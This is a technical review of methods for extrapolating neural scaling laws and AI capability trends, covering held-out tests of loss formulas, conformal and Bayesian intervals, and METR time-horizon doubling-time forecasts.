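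*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which fits such curves, similarly finds that a sharp break well beyond the data can't be predicted however many runs there are. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to several inputs but still need some runs close enough to the break. Milder departures occur in practice. In a study of mixed and repeated training text, *InfoLaw* (2026) shows that a conventional power law fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters increasingly underestimates the loss of larger ones.

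### The case for a formula

The fitted formula is still a reasonable choice. The weakest assumptions in the table leave a range of 1.5 to 2.2 nats at 10^24 FLOP, which is too wide for a developer to plan a training run, so an analyst who wants a useful number has to assume more. A power law with a floor gives a definite forecast that a single larger run can show to be wrong, and its constants are easy to compare across studies.

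Extrapolation also sometimes works over long distances. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law that predicted the losses of five later models to within 1 per cent, at up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Over that distance, a curvature limit of 0.06 would have allowed an error of about 3 per cent either way, even if the tangent were known exactly.

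A stronger argument would be a theory that explains why the loss follows a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer one for the case in which training text is the only thing in short supply. It has four steps:

1. Words far apart in a text are less closely related than neighbours. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
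2. A model trained on P tokens can't detect a correlation smaller than the sampling noise, which is of order 1/√P. It can therefore use only about the last P^(1/(2β)) tokens when it predicts the next one.
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose that the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens the model can use.
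4. Substituting the usable length from step 2 into step 3 gives a loss above the floor that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The last step also requires that the model learn quickly from text within its usable length, so that the main source of error is not using earlier text. Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence for this condition in their experiments but expect it not to hold for shallow networks.

They measured β from counts of token pairs and γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. These values predict a learning-curve exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested. Because the exponents were not fitted to the learning curves, this agreement is much better evidence for a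 power law than another learning curve that looks straight on logarithmic axes.

The theory's forecasts are still imprecise, though. Over a hundredfold increase in data, an uncertainty of 0.025 in the exponent makes the predicted loss above the floor uncertain by about 12 per cent. The theory also doesn't give the floor or the multiplying constant, so an analyst would still have to estimate those from her runs.

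### How far the theory reaches

The theory derives a power law for the loss from power laws in the text, which also hold only over a limited range. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the exponent for short distances because their models could use only a few tens of tokens. According to their formula, doubling the usable length takes about 3.7 times as much data. A moderately larger training set could therefore let the model use distances where the other exponent applies, and the loss curve would bend. The loss would fall faster if the correlations fell more slowly at those distances, and more slowly if they fell faster.

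The theory is more useful than a fitted curve in this respect, because it might let researchers find a coming bend before any run reaches it. They can count token pairs in a large corpus without training a large model on it, but they would still need to know γ at longer distances, which requires trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that they have not tested the theory on trillions of tokens or on contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, the scales that matter to large developers.

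Zhao and Ren derive power laws in other ways. In one of their models, each additional parameter lets a network divide its inputs into finer cells. The error is at most a constant times a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent that depends on how smooth the target is and how many dimensions the inputs really have. The actual curve could fall faster than this bound, or unevenly beneath it.

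Another of their models treats language as a list of features, ranked from common to rare. The feature of rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^(−q) and contributes an error proportional to r^(−v) until it appears in the training data. If the list is infinite, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent (v − 1)/q.

Several different mechanisms can produce a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues note that Barkeshli and colleagues observed one when training on random walks on graphs, data with no explicit power-law structure. This makes it less surprising that power laws fit so many scaling curves. But a good fit doesn't show which mechanism is at work, and the mechanisms may stop working at different scales.

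The list of features shows what could go wrong if it is long but finite. If we assume for simplicity that the model learns features strictly in order, from the most common to the rarest, the total error from features it hasn't learned yet is a power law minus a constant. The constant is the error that rarer features would have added if the list had continued forever. Until the model has learned the whole list, the loss follows an exact power law with a floor that is too low by that constant. After that, the loss stays at the true floor.

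If the constant were 0.05 nats, an analyst with runs only from the earlier stage would get a perfect fit but estimate the floor 0.05 nats too low. She would forecast improvement at scales where none was left. In the more realistic version, where a model first encounters each feature at a random point, the corner is rounded, and runs near it would show some sign of the change.

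## Checking intervals against larger held-out runs

An analyst can test a scaling forecast without training a larger model by holding out the largest existing runs, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the held-out losses. This gives direct evidence about extrapolation, but only from the scale of the fitted runs to that of the held-out ones.

That distance is often short. In the running example, the top tenth of the 200 runs spans only a factor of 2.5 in compute. A straight line fitted to the other 180 runs would miss the held-out log losses by about 0.024, compared with about 0.013 in ordinary cross-validation, and nearly all the misses would be in the same direction. The analyst would notice that something was wrong, but not that the line's error reaches 0.11 at 10^24 FLOP.

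### Six formulas on nine sets of runs

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind, using nine sets of models. Bryant and Liu trained four of the sets themselves: classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for photographs (CIFAR-100), networks that solve a fluid-flow equation (Darcy), and small language models trained on TinyStories. The other five are published grids of language models, including the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs and the 404-run Farseer grid that *Skaling* also uses.

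Bryant and Liu propose a formula for models that see the same data many times:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = A/N^a + B/T^b + F N^c/D^d.

D is the number of distinct training examples, and T is the number of examples seen, including repeats. The last term in h is an overfitting penalty that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly (10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), and the factor h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss below L₀. The formula reduces to Chinchilla's when h is small, overfitting is negligible, and the model sees each example once.

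The formula has eight constants to fit and five competitors. The Chinchilla formula has five constants. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a seven-constant version of it in which text adds less each time it is repeated. The Farseer formula has nine constants and lets the loss floor and the data exponent depend on model size. The other two, a broken power law and a three-constant formula called M4, each describe the loss as a function of a single input.

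For each set, Bryant and Liu held out the 10 per cent of runs that used the most compute and refitted every formula to 200 bootstrap resamples of the rest. The table gives the median root-mean-square error in log loss on the held-out runs. An error of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of the loss.

| Runs | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Broken power law | Farseer | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.308 | 1.363 | 0.127 |
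| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.138 | 0.621 | 0.083 |
| Darcy | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.411 | 0.343 | 0.169 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.336 | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Chinchilla grid | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff grid | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.060 |
| Gadre grid | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Porian grid | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| Farseer grid | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

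M4 did about as badly as the broken power law. In a second round, Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most distinct data instead. Across both rounds, their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests, and in those 16 the next-best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

On the Chinchilla grid, 95 per cent of the refits of the Chinchilla formula had errors between 0.016 and 0.027, compared with 0.005 to 0.012 for the new formula. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to come from an unlucky set of training runs. The difference is good evidence that the Chinchilla formula has slightly the wrong shape at the upper end of its own data.

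The winning formula's constants are much less trustworthy than its predictions. Fitted to all 245 Chinchilla runs, it gives a floor of 1.46 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 1.88. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula to nearly the same runs gave 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Each Chinchilla model was trained on its text only once, yet the "overfitting" term supplies 64 per cent of h at the centre of the grid, because in this fit it acts as a second power law in the amount of data. A formula can therefore predict well at scales slightly above the fitted runs even when those runs barely constrain its floor, which matters most for distant forecasts.

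Bryant and Liu also count how often their formula beats each rival across the 200 resamples, and report that all 16 of its leads are significant at p < 0.001. These p-values mean little because the test treats each resample as a new trial, even though the held-out runs are the same every time. Drawing more resamples would make almost any lead significant. The Gadre grid has only 35 runs, four of them held out, and Bryant and Liu themselves say they would give little weight to a narrow margin there.

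### When validation inside the range picks the wrong formula

TinyStories is the more instructive case because the usual check, random fivefold cross-validation, is misleading there. The table compares the cross-validation errors with errors on the highest-compute tenth of runs.

| Runs | Formula | Cross-validation | Highest-compute tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Bryant and Liu | 0.076 | 0.183 |
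| TinyStories | Bryant and Liu, without the ceiling L₀ | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TinyStories | Muennighoff | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Chinchilla grid | Bryant and Liu | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Chinchilla grid | Chinchilla | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Cross-validation would have led to the worse choice of formula on both datasets. On TinyStories, the new formula scored slightly better in cross-validation, but its errors on the larger held-out runs were more than twice as large as those of Muennighoff's formula. On the Chinchilla grid, Muennighoff's formula scored better in cross-validation but had larger errors on the held-out runs.

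One bad fold partly explains the Chinchilla result. The new formula's errors in the five folds ranged from 0.005 to 0.090, and the worst fold accounts for most of its average. Without each formula's worst fold, the two averages would be about 0.012 and 0.014. Bryant and Liu kept the five outlying runs that Epoch AI had left out of its main fit, and these may have caused the large error.

The TinyStories result is harder to dismiss. Removing the ceiling changes the cross-validation error by only 0.002 but cuts the error at high compute by a third. In-range data therefore barely distinguish the two versions of the formula, even though their predictions differ considerably just above the range. Removing the ceiling isn't a general remedy, since it nearly doubles both errors on CIFAR-100. The formula also doesn't fail at every kind of extrapolation. When Bryant and Liu held out the TinyStories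 runs with the most distinct data, its error was 0.056, slightly lower than the 0.063 for Muennighoff's formula.

Random cross-validation mostly measures interpolation. It can detect when a formula misses a bend in the middle of the data, but it provides very little evidence about which of two well-fitting formulas to extrapolate. An analyst choosing a formula for extrapolation should validate it on the largest runs in her fitting set and hold back still larger ones for the final test.

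A test is too generous if the same held-out runs are used both to select a formula's constants and to measure its error. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) compares formulas for a method that trains several copies of a model in parallel with little communication between them. The researchers held out every run at the largest size, 2.4 billion parameters, and found that a plain power law and a formula with separate additive terms extrapolated significantly worse than more flexible formulas. But they also used the losses from those runs to select each formula's constants. The reported errors are therefore probably lower than a forecaster without those losses would have achieved, and the selection could have helped the more flexible formulas more.

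### Testing over a longer distance

The Farseer data allow a test of somewhat longer extrapolation. They include seven large held-out models, trained with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. Bryant and Liu fitted the formulas to the other runs and predicted the losses of these seven. Their formula was about as accurate as Farseer's own, which was designed for this grid, and the Chinchilla formula overestimated the losses.

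In the running example, if all seven such runs were at 5.4 times the analyst's largest budget, their average log loss would have a standard error of about 0.004. The straight line is off by 0.046 there, so the test would easily detect this error. The quadratic and the power law with a floor of 1.45 nats differ by only about 0.001 at that budget, so the test could not separate them, even though they differ by 0.03 at 10^26 FLOP.

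A larger test on the same grid supports the same conclusion about the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* holds out 112 of the most compute-intensive Farseer runs and reports an average error of 0.60 per cent for its own formula, which lets the effects of model size and data interact. The Chinchilla formula's average error is 3.9 times as large, or about 2.3 per cent. Its error is largest, at 3.5 per cent, for models near the best split between size and data. Developers who follow Chinchilla's advice train models in that region, so the overall average understates the error that matters to them.

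The number of constants doesn't explain these differences. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) includes three formulas for training on limited data, each with seven constants, which explain 94, 89 and 73 per cent of the variance on test data. The weakest adds separate terms for model size, total data and distinct data, whereas the strongest lets the amount of distinct data change the effect of model size. An additive formula can't represent that interaction, even with precisely estimated constants.

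Some formulas also rule out a result that a developer needs to know about. Barseghyan and colleagues trained image models on satellite pictures from the Maxar collection, using either the full pool of 51 million images or a random 1.5 per cent of it. With 200 million image presentations in each case, training on the subset gave an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent on later tasks, and training on the full pool gave 89.1 per cent. None of the three existing formulas they tested can predict higher accuracy from a smaller pool at the same budget.

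Small runs can favor the wrong choice even when the extrapolation is short. On ImageNet, the same study found that half the pool beat the whole pool by 0.9 percentage points at 20 million presentations, but was 4.7 points behind when the budget was five times larger, at 100 million.

### A held-out test of a changing recipe

Larger runs can also show that the training recipe, rather than the formula, has stopped working. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained repeatedly on a fixed text of 100 million tokens. The paper compared several formulas for repeated data, including Bryant and Liu's, and one by Lovelace and colleagues generally fitted the runs best. It extends the Chinchilla formula with an overfitting penalty that grows with model size and the number of passes through the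 text.

That formula predicts that, under the earlier recipe, the loss stops falling at about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and then rises, even when the developer splits each budget optimally between model size and passes. Earlier studies did not address this because their budgets were too small to reach the turning point. The recipe kept the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that discourages large weights) fixed, although their best values change greatly with scale.

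Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting these settings and also spent compute on ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The old recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP. The new one reached 3.27 at the same budget and fell below 3.20 at 10^20. The team checked its prescriptions at up to 12 times the compute of the runs used for fitting.

The old curve may have correctly forecast results for the old recipe. An interval around it would still have been useless to a developer who retuned her settings for the larger run, because that run would have followed a different curve. A held-out test can detect this kind of error only if its larger runs use the recipe that the developer will use.

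### Broken power laws with one input and with several

Broken power laws did poorly in the comparison by Bryant and Liu, even though they can follow bends that other formulas miss. On the Farseer grid, the broken power law's error was 0.104, about five times that of the Chinchilla formula. Allowing two breaks instead of one made almost no difference. The broken power law probably did poorly because it had only one input. Runs with the same value of that input can have different losses because they divide their compute differently between model size and data, and adding bends to a single curve can't account for this.

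*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, by Caballero and colleagues, removes this limit by letting breaks depend on model size, data, training steps and other settings together. On held-out larger runs, its formula was the most accurate of those compared in 14 of 23 image tasks and eight of nine language tasks. Its error was 0.004 on loss data from the Chinchilla study, compared with 0.017 for the Chinchilla formula, and 0.008 on runs with repeated text, compared with 0.062 for Muennighoff's formula. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bryant and Liu, because they held out different runs.

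The full formula usually extrapolated better than three simpler versions, even though those can also approximate any smooth surface if they have enough breaks. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain its success. The full version also has more structure built in, such as a separate limit on performance when any one resource runs short.

To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues set aside some of the fitting data for validation, so that no remaining run is larger than a validation run in every respect. This imitates extrapolation much better than a random split. The validation runs can show that the curve needs another break, but only if they are large enough to reach the bend. The paper's reported error ranges describe how precisely the held-out runs measure the average error, so they aren't intervals for a future loss.

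### Intervals built from past forecasting errors

Conformal prediction turns held-out errors into an interval. Instead of deriving the error bar from a formula's assumptions, the analyst measures how badly the formula has predicted runs it had not seen. Bryant and Liu recommend this over the spread of bootstrap refits, which omits both the noise in a new run and any systematic error in the formula's shape. Their procedure for forecasts at higher compute is as follows:

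1. Sort the runs by compute and place a cut 40 per cent of the way up.
2. Fit the formula to the runs below the cut and predict every run above it.
3. Record each error, meaning the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the observed loss.
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85 per cent.
5. Find the values that leave 5 per cent of all the errors below and 5 per cent above. Subtract these two values from the log of a new prediction to get the ends of a 90 per cent interval.

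The interval's two ends need not be equally far from the prediction. In the running example, the straight line nearly always predicts too low a loss for the runs above the cut, so the interval for a new run starts almost exactly at the line's prediction and extends about 0.06 above it. This partly corrects for the line's bias. At 5.4 times the largest budget, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.76 and contains the true average of 0.74.

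At 10^24 FLOP, the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.61, which lies below the true value of 0.66. The procedure adds the same allowance to every forecast, but the line's error grows with the distance extrapolated. The interval contains the true average only up to about 12 times the largest budget. Half of the recorded errors come from forecasts at no more than about six times the cut, so the allowance mostly reflects short extrapolations.

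Using only long backtests would help but would not be enough. If the analyst fits her line to runs below 10^20 FLOP and predicts the loss at 10^22, again a hundredfold extrapolation, the error is about 0.065. The final line's error at 10^24 is 0.11, because it is fitted over twice the range of compute on a log scale and so fits less closely.

### What exchangeability requires

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new error and the recorded ones have the same joint distribution in any order. Under exchangeability, if there are n recorded errors, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore falls among the most extreme 10 per cent about 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the formula is right.

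A forecast at a new scale violates this condition because every recorded error comes from a run inside the observed range, while the next error comes from outside it. Bryant and Liu acknowledge the problem and try to reduce it by recording errors in the direction of the extrapolation. Those errors are more relevant, but the new error is still not exchangeable with them. The interval also assumes that the formula fails no worse at the next scale than it did at earlier ones, and a break in the curve just above the largest run would violate that assumption.

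The procedure also reuses runs: with 200 runs in total, it collects about 750 errors from only 120 distinct runs, and the largest 30 appear in all ten rounds. A run's errors in different rounds share the same noise, and successive fits share most of their data. The usual adjustment for the number of errors assumes they are independent, so the ends of the interval are less certain than the adjustment implies.

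The early fits also use less data than the final one, which can make the interval too wide. With the correct quadratic formula, the analyst's first fit would use only the 80 runs between 10^18 and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and its prediction at 10^22 would have a standard error of about 0.06. A forecast slightly above 10^22 that uses all 200 runs would be far more precise, but the large early errors would still widen its interval.

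Bryant and Liu plot their 90 per cent intervals for held-out runs on the Chinchilla, TinyStories and Farseer data but give no coverage rates. The intervals are wider on TinyStories, where all the formulas predict poorly, and the Chinchilla formula gets a wider interval than the two better formulas on the seven large Farseer models. Both patterns are sensible, but seven runs are too few to establish coverage. If the runs were independent, correct 90 per cent intervals would contain all seven only 48 per cent of the time, and intervals with 80 per cent coverage would do so 21 per cent of the time.

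### Predictors that learn from other training runs

Hu and colleagues do report coverage for a neural network that predicts benchmark accuracy. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicts accuracy over the rest, up to five times the observed compute.

The network outputs five quantiles instead of a single number. For the 10 per cent quantile, training penalises an outcome below the prediction nine times as heavily as one the same distance above it, so the average penalty is lowest when 10 per cent of outcomes fall below the prediction. The range between the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles should therefore contain 80 per cent of outcomes. It contained 77.6 per cent for the full network and 74.6 per cent for a version that was given earlier accuracies but no information about the losses on individual tokens.

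This is a small shortfall, and the test included models unlike those in the network's training set, which had 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also tested the network on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and on OLMo-Hybrid, which isn't a standard transformer. On these two families, logistic curves and broken power laws had about four times the error they had on new random seeds of familiar models, even though they received the true future loss as an input.

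The coverage figures pool many tasks, models and points in training, so an overall rate of 77.6 per cent could combine intervals that are too wide for easy tasks with intervals that are too narrow for hard ones. A developer also can't use the rate to judge how often the intervals will contain the result for the first model at a new scale. Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction to get a formal guarantee, but that guarantee would again require the new run to resemble the old ones.

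Intervals for single benchmarks can also be wide because models of similar size differ. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats benchmark scores as depending on four underlying abilities that grow with scale, and fits this model to two public leaderboards. When predicting a test model, it leaves out related models of the same size. Nearly all of its 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the observed scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were wide. The width came mainly from real variation between models rather than uncertainty about the fitted constants, so more data would do little to narrow it. These intervals test whether the fitted model transfers to other model families, but they are weaker evidence about a model much larger than any on the leaderboards.

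### Averaging over formulas

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a single formula can average over several. In the Bayesian version, she gives each possible curve a prior weight, increases the weights of curves that fit her runs well, and takes an interval from the weighted forecasts.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* extrapolates scaling curves with a neural network trained on artificial curves drawn from a prior designed for scaling laws. Given the first points of a curve, the network returns a distribution over the rest, so the analyst doesn't have to fit every candidate formula. The prior includes curves that get worse before they improve. On real scaling data, the method gave better uncertainty estimates than a general-purpose network of the same type and than standard Bayesian simulation methods. Its predictions can include a kind of bend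 that the observed runs have not reached, provided the prior gives such bends enough weight. Its intervals have their stated coverage on average over curves drawn from the prior, a weaker property than the honesty of the bands discussed earlier.

Even when the formula is the same, curves that fit the data almost equally well can disagree widely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They compared the curves at 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data. The differences in loss are much smaller because scaling curves are flat. On the published Chinchilla curve, starting from 10^24 FLOP, those two factors correspond to about 0.07 and 0.11 nats.

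Part of this spread came from poor searches, since the usual fits had fitting losses 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But better optimisation doesn't remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants, both provably within 1 per cent of the best fit, whose forecasts differed 75-fold in compute. Their algorithm divides the space of constants into boxes, calculates the best fit each box could contain, and discards those that can't contain a near-optimal fit. The remaining boxes give guaranteed limits on what any near-optimal fit predicts at a chosen scale.

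These limits are a good check on a narrow bootstrap interval, even 300-fold beyond the data. They aren't a confidence band, because the 1 per cent threshold doesn't correspond to a coverage probability. They also include only curves of the chosen form, so they can't show that the form is wrong.

Averaging over different forms addresses that omission, but the runs may provide little evidence about how to weight them. Suppose the analyst in the running example starts with equal weights on the quadratic and the power law with a floor of 1.45 nats. The two curves are so close over the observed range that her 200 runs would typically change the odds between them by less than a third, mostly by chance. Her averaged forecast at 10^26 FLOP, where the curves differ more, would depend almost entirely on her starting weights.

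## Capability trends plotted against time

Many forecasts of AI progress plot models' scores against their release dates instead of compute, fit a straight line and read off the date at which the line reaches some threshold. The line is a fitted formula with two constants, so its error bar has the same weakness as a scaling law's: it assumes the formula is right. Every such forecast is also an extrapolation, because nobody has scores for future models. Analysts can repeat a training run with a new random seed to see how much its results vary by chance, but they can't repeat a year of model releases.

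The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes on half of its attempts. It measures difficulty, not how long the model spends on a task. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

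### How METR estimates a horizon

METR pays skilled contractors to do its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's guess if there are none. The suite that METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks in 80 families. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

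P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes. That makes β about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only a third. The curve is so shallow that it is hard to tell exactly where success drops to 50 per cent.

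The published interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts, so it accounts for the choice of tasks and for luck in the attempts. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress.

The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the shape of the logistic curve or for errors in the human times. METR (2026) tested both. Reasonable alternative curves, including a spline with 15 knots, gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Oddly, when METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which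 raised the estimate at the long end.

Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because of a few optimisation tasks. METR also corrected for noise in the human times by adding extra noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate by 25 to 40 per cent, but METR considers the correction very uncertain. Most of these alternative estimates still fall inside the published interval, mainly because it is so wide.

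METR warns on its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used there. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one work week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

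### The case for a straight line

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

log2 h = c + x/d,

where x is the date and d is the doubling time. METR defends this choice by pointing out that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

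That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The comparison with a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date, was also made before most of the recent speed-up.

### A new slope, a curve or noise

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He judged progress to be perhaps 50 per cent faster than before.

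At the time, noise could have explained the difference. Suppose the 2025 figure came from five models spread evenly over eight months, with a scatter around the trend of 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time would then run from about 90 to 300 days, which includes all three of Greenblatt's figures.

Noise is a much weaker explanation now. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every 210 days from there would have given about 11 hours by late November 2026, and doubling every 135 days about 26 hours. The reported figure is roughly 40 hours. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain a result nearly four times the 210-day projection.

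Some of the acceleration in 2023 and 2024 may have come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a spline to convert human time into difficulty for AI, based on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. A model that improves at a steady rate would therefore pass through that range quickly. Leading models did so mostly in 2023 and 2024, so this effect could not explain the growth since.

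Even if progress did speed up, the forecaster still has to decide whether the slope changed once or is still changing. Suppose she has 24 models spread evenly over six years, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings. She fits a straight line and extends it two years beyond the last model. The table shows the results without noise under three trends. The trend in the last row accelerates steadily, but its average speeds over the first four years and the last two are the same as in the second row.

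| True trend | Doubling time from the line | Error two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days throughout | 210 days | None |
| 210 days, then 135 for the last two years | 184 days | 2.3 doublings too low |
| Steady acceleration | 177 days | 3.5 doublings too low |

The line's nominal 95 per cent interval extends only 0.6 to 0.8 doublings each way. It has the right coverage in the first case but misses badly in the other two, where the true horizon is about 5 and 11 times the forecast.

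Adding a squared term would probably reveal the bend in the last case, but it wouldn't show what kind of bend. A trend whose doubling time dropped once, from 231 days to 144 halfway through, would typically differ from the steadily accelerating trend by only 0.1 doublings over the six years. Two years after that period, it would be 1.8 doublings below the accelerating trend.

People have proposed other shapes too. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth rose from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year and will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits a related METR chart of Anthropic's models quite well. A jump makes every later milestone arrive earlier by the same amount, while a steeper slope has a larger effect on more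 distant milestones.

### What a band for the trend would need

A series band would replace the straight line with a curve that has more terms, but the data support very few. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Even a quadratic, with three coefficients, would leave only 11 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

Successive models also aren't independent. They often share a developer, training data or even the same pretrained base, so one unusually good base can raise several points in a row. If the deviations of neighbouring models from the trend have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further model, the standard error of the slope is about 1.7 times the figure from an ordinary regression. The band methods for dependent data don't account for this kind of correlation.

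METR's task bootstrap treats each model separately, although the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of long tasks would raise the estimated horizons of all the recent models together. To get an interval for the doubling time, an analyst should therefore use the same resampled tasks for every model and refit the whole trend on each resample.

Selection also biases the trend, because it follows the record-holding models and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three models were equally capable and each had an independent error of 0.3 doublings, the top scorer's measured horizon would be about 0.25 doublings too long on average. This mostly shifts the line upwards. If the number of competing models rose from one to three over six years, the slope would be only about 2 per cent too steep.

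The most recent scores have the largest errors and a strong influence on the slope. Errors in the human times matter less if they affect all tasks in the same proportion, because they then shift every log horizon by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the trend. The horizon intervals widened by 14 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

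METR may have used stronger contractors on harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. If true length were proportional to recorded length to the power 1.1, each recorded doubling would be 1.1 true doublings, and a four-month doubling time would become about 3.6 months.

Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. METR's move to the new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not improved. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). Its slope is similar to METR's, but it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. At the WeirdML growth rate, a horizon takes about eight months to grow from 12 to 38 hours.

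Even if a band accounted for all of this, the forecaster would still need a formula or a limit on curvature to extend it into next year, as they would to extend one to more compute.

### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much these choices matter. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, the forecasters cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, and the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

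A simplified calculation gives a similar shift. If the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon reaches one working year after 7.4 doublings and three working years after 9.0.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | March 2030 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | June 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | February 2029 |
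| 4 months | 1 year | July 2028 |
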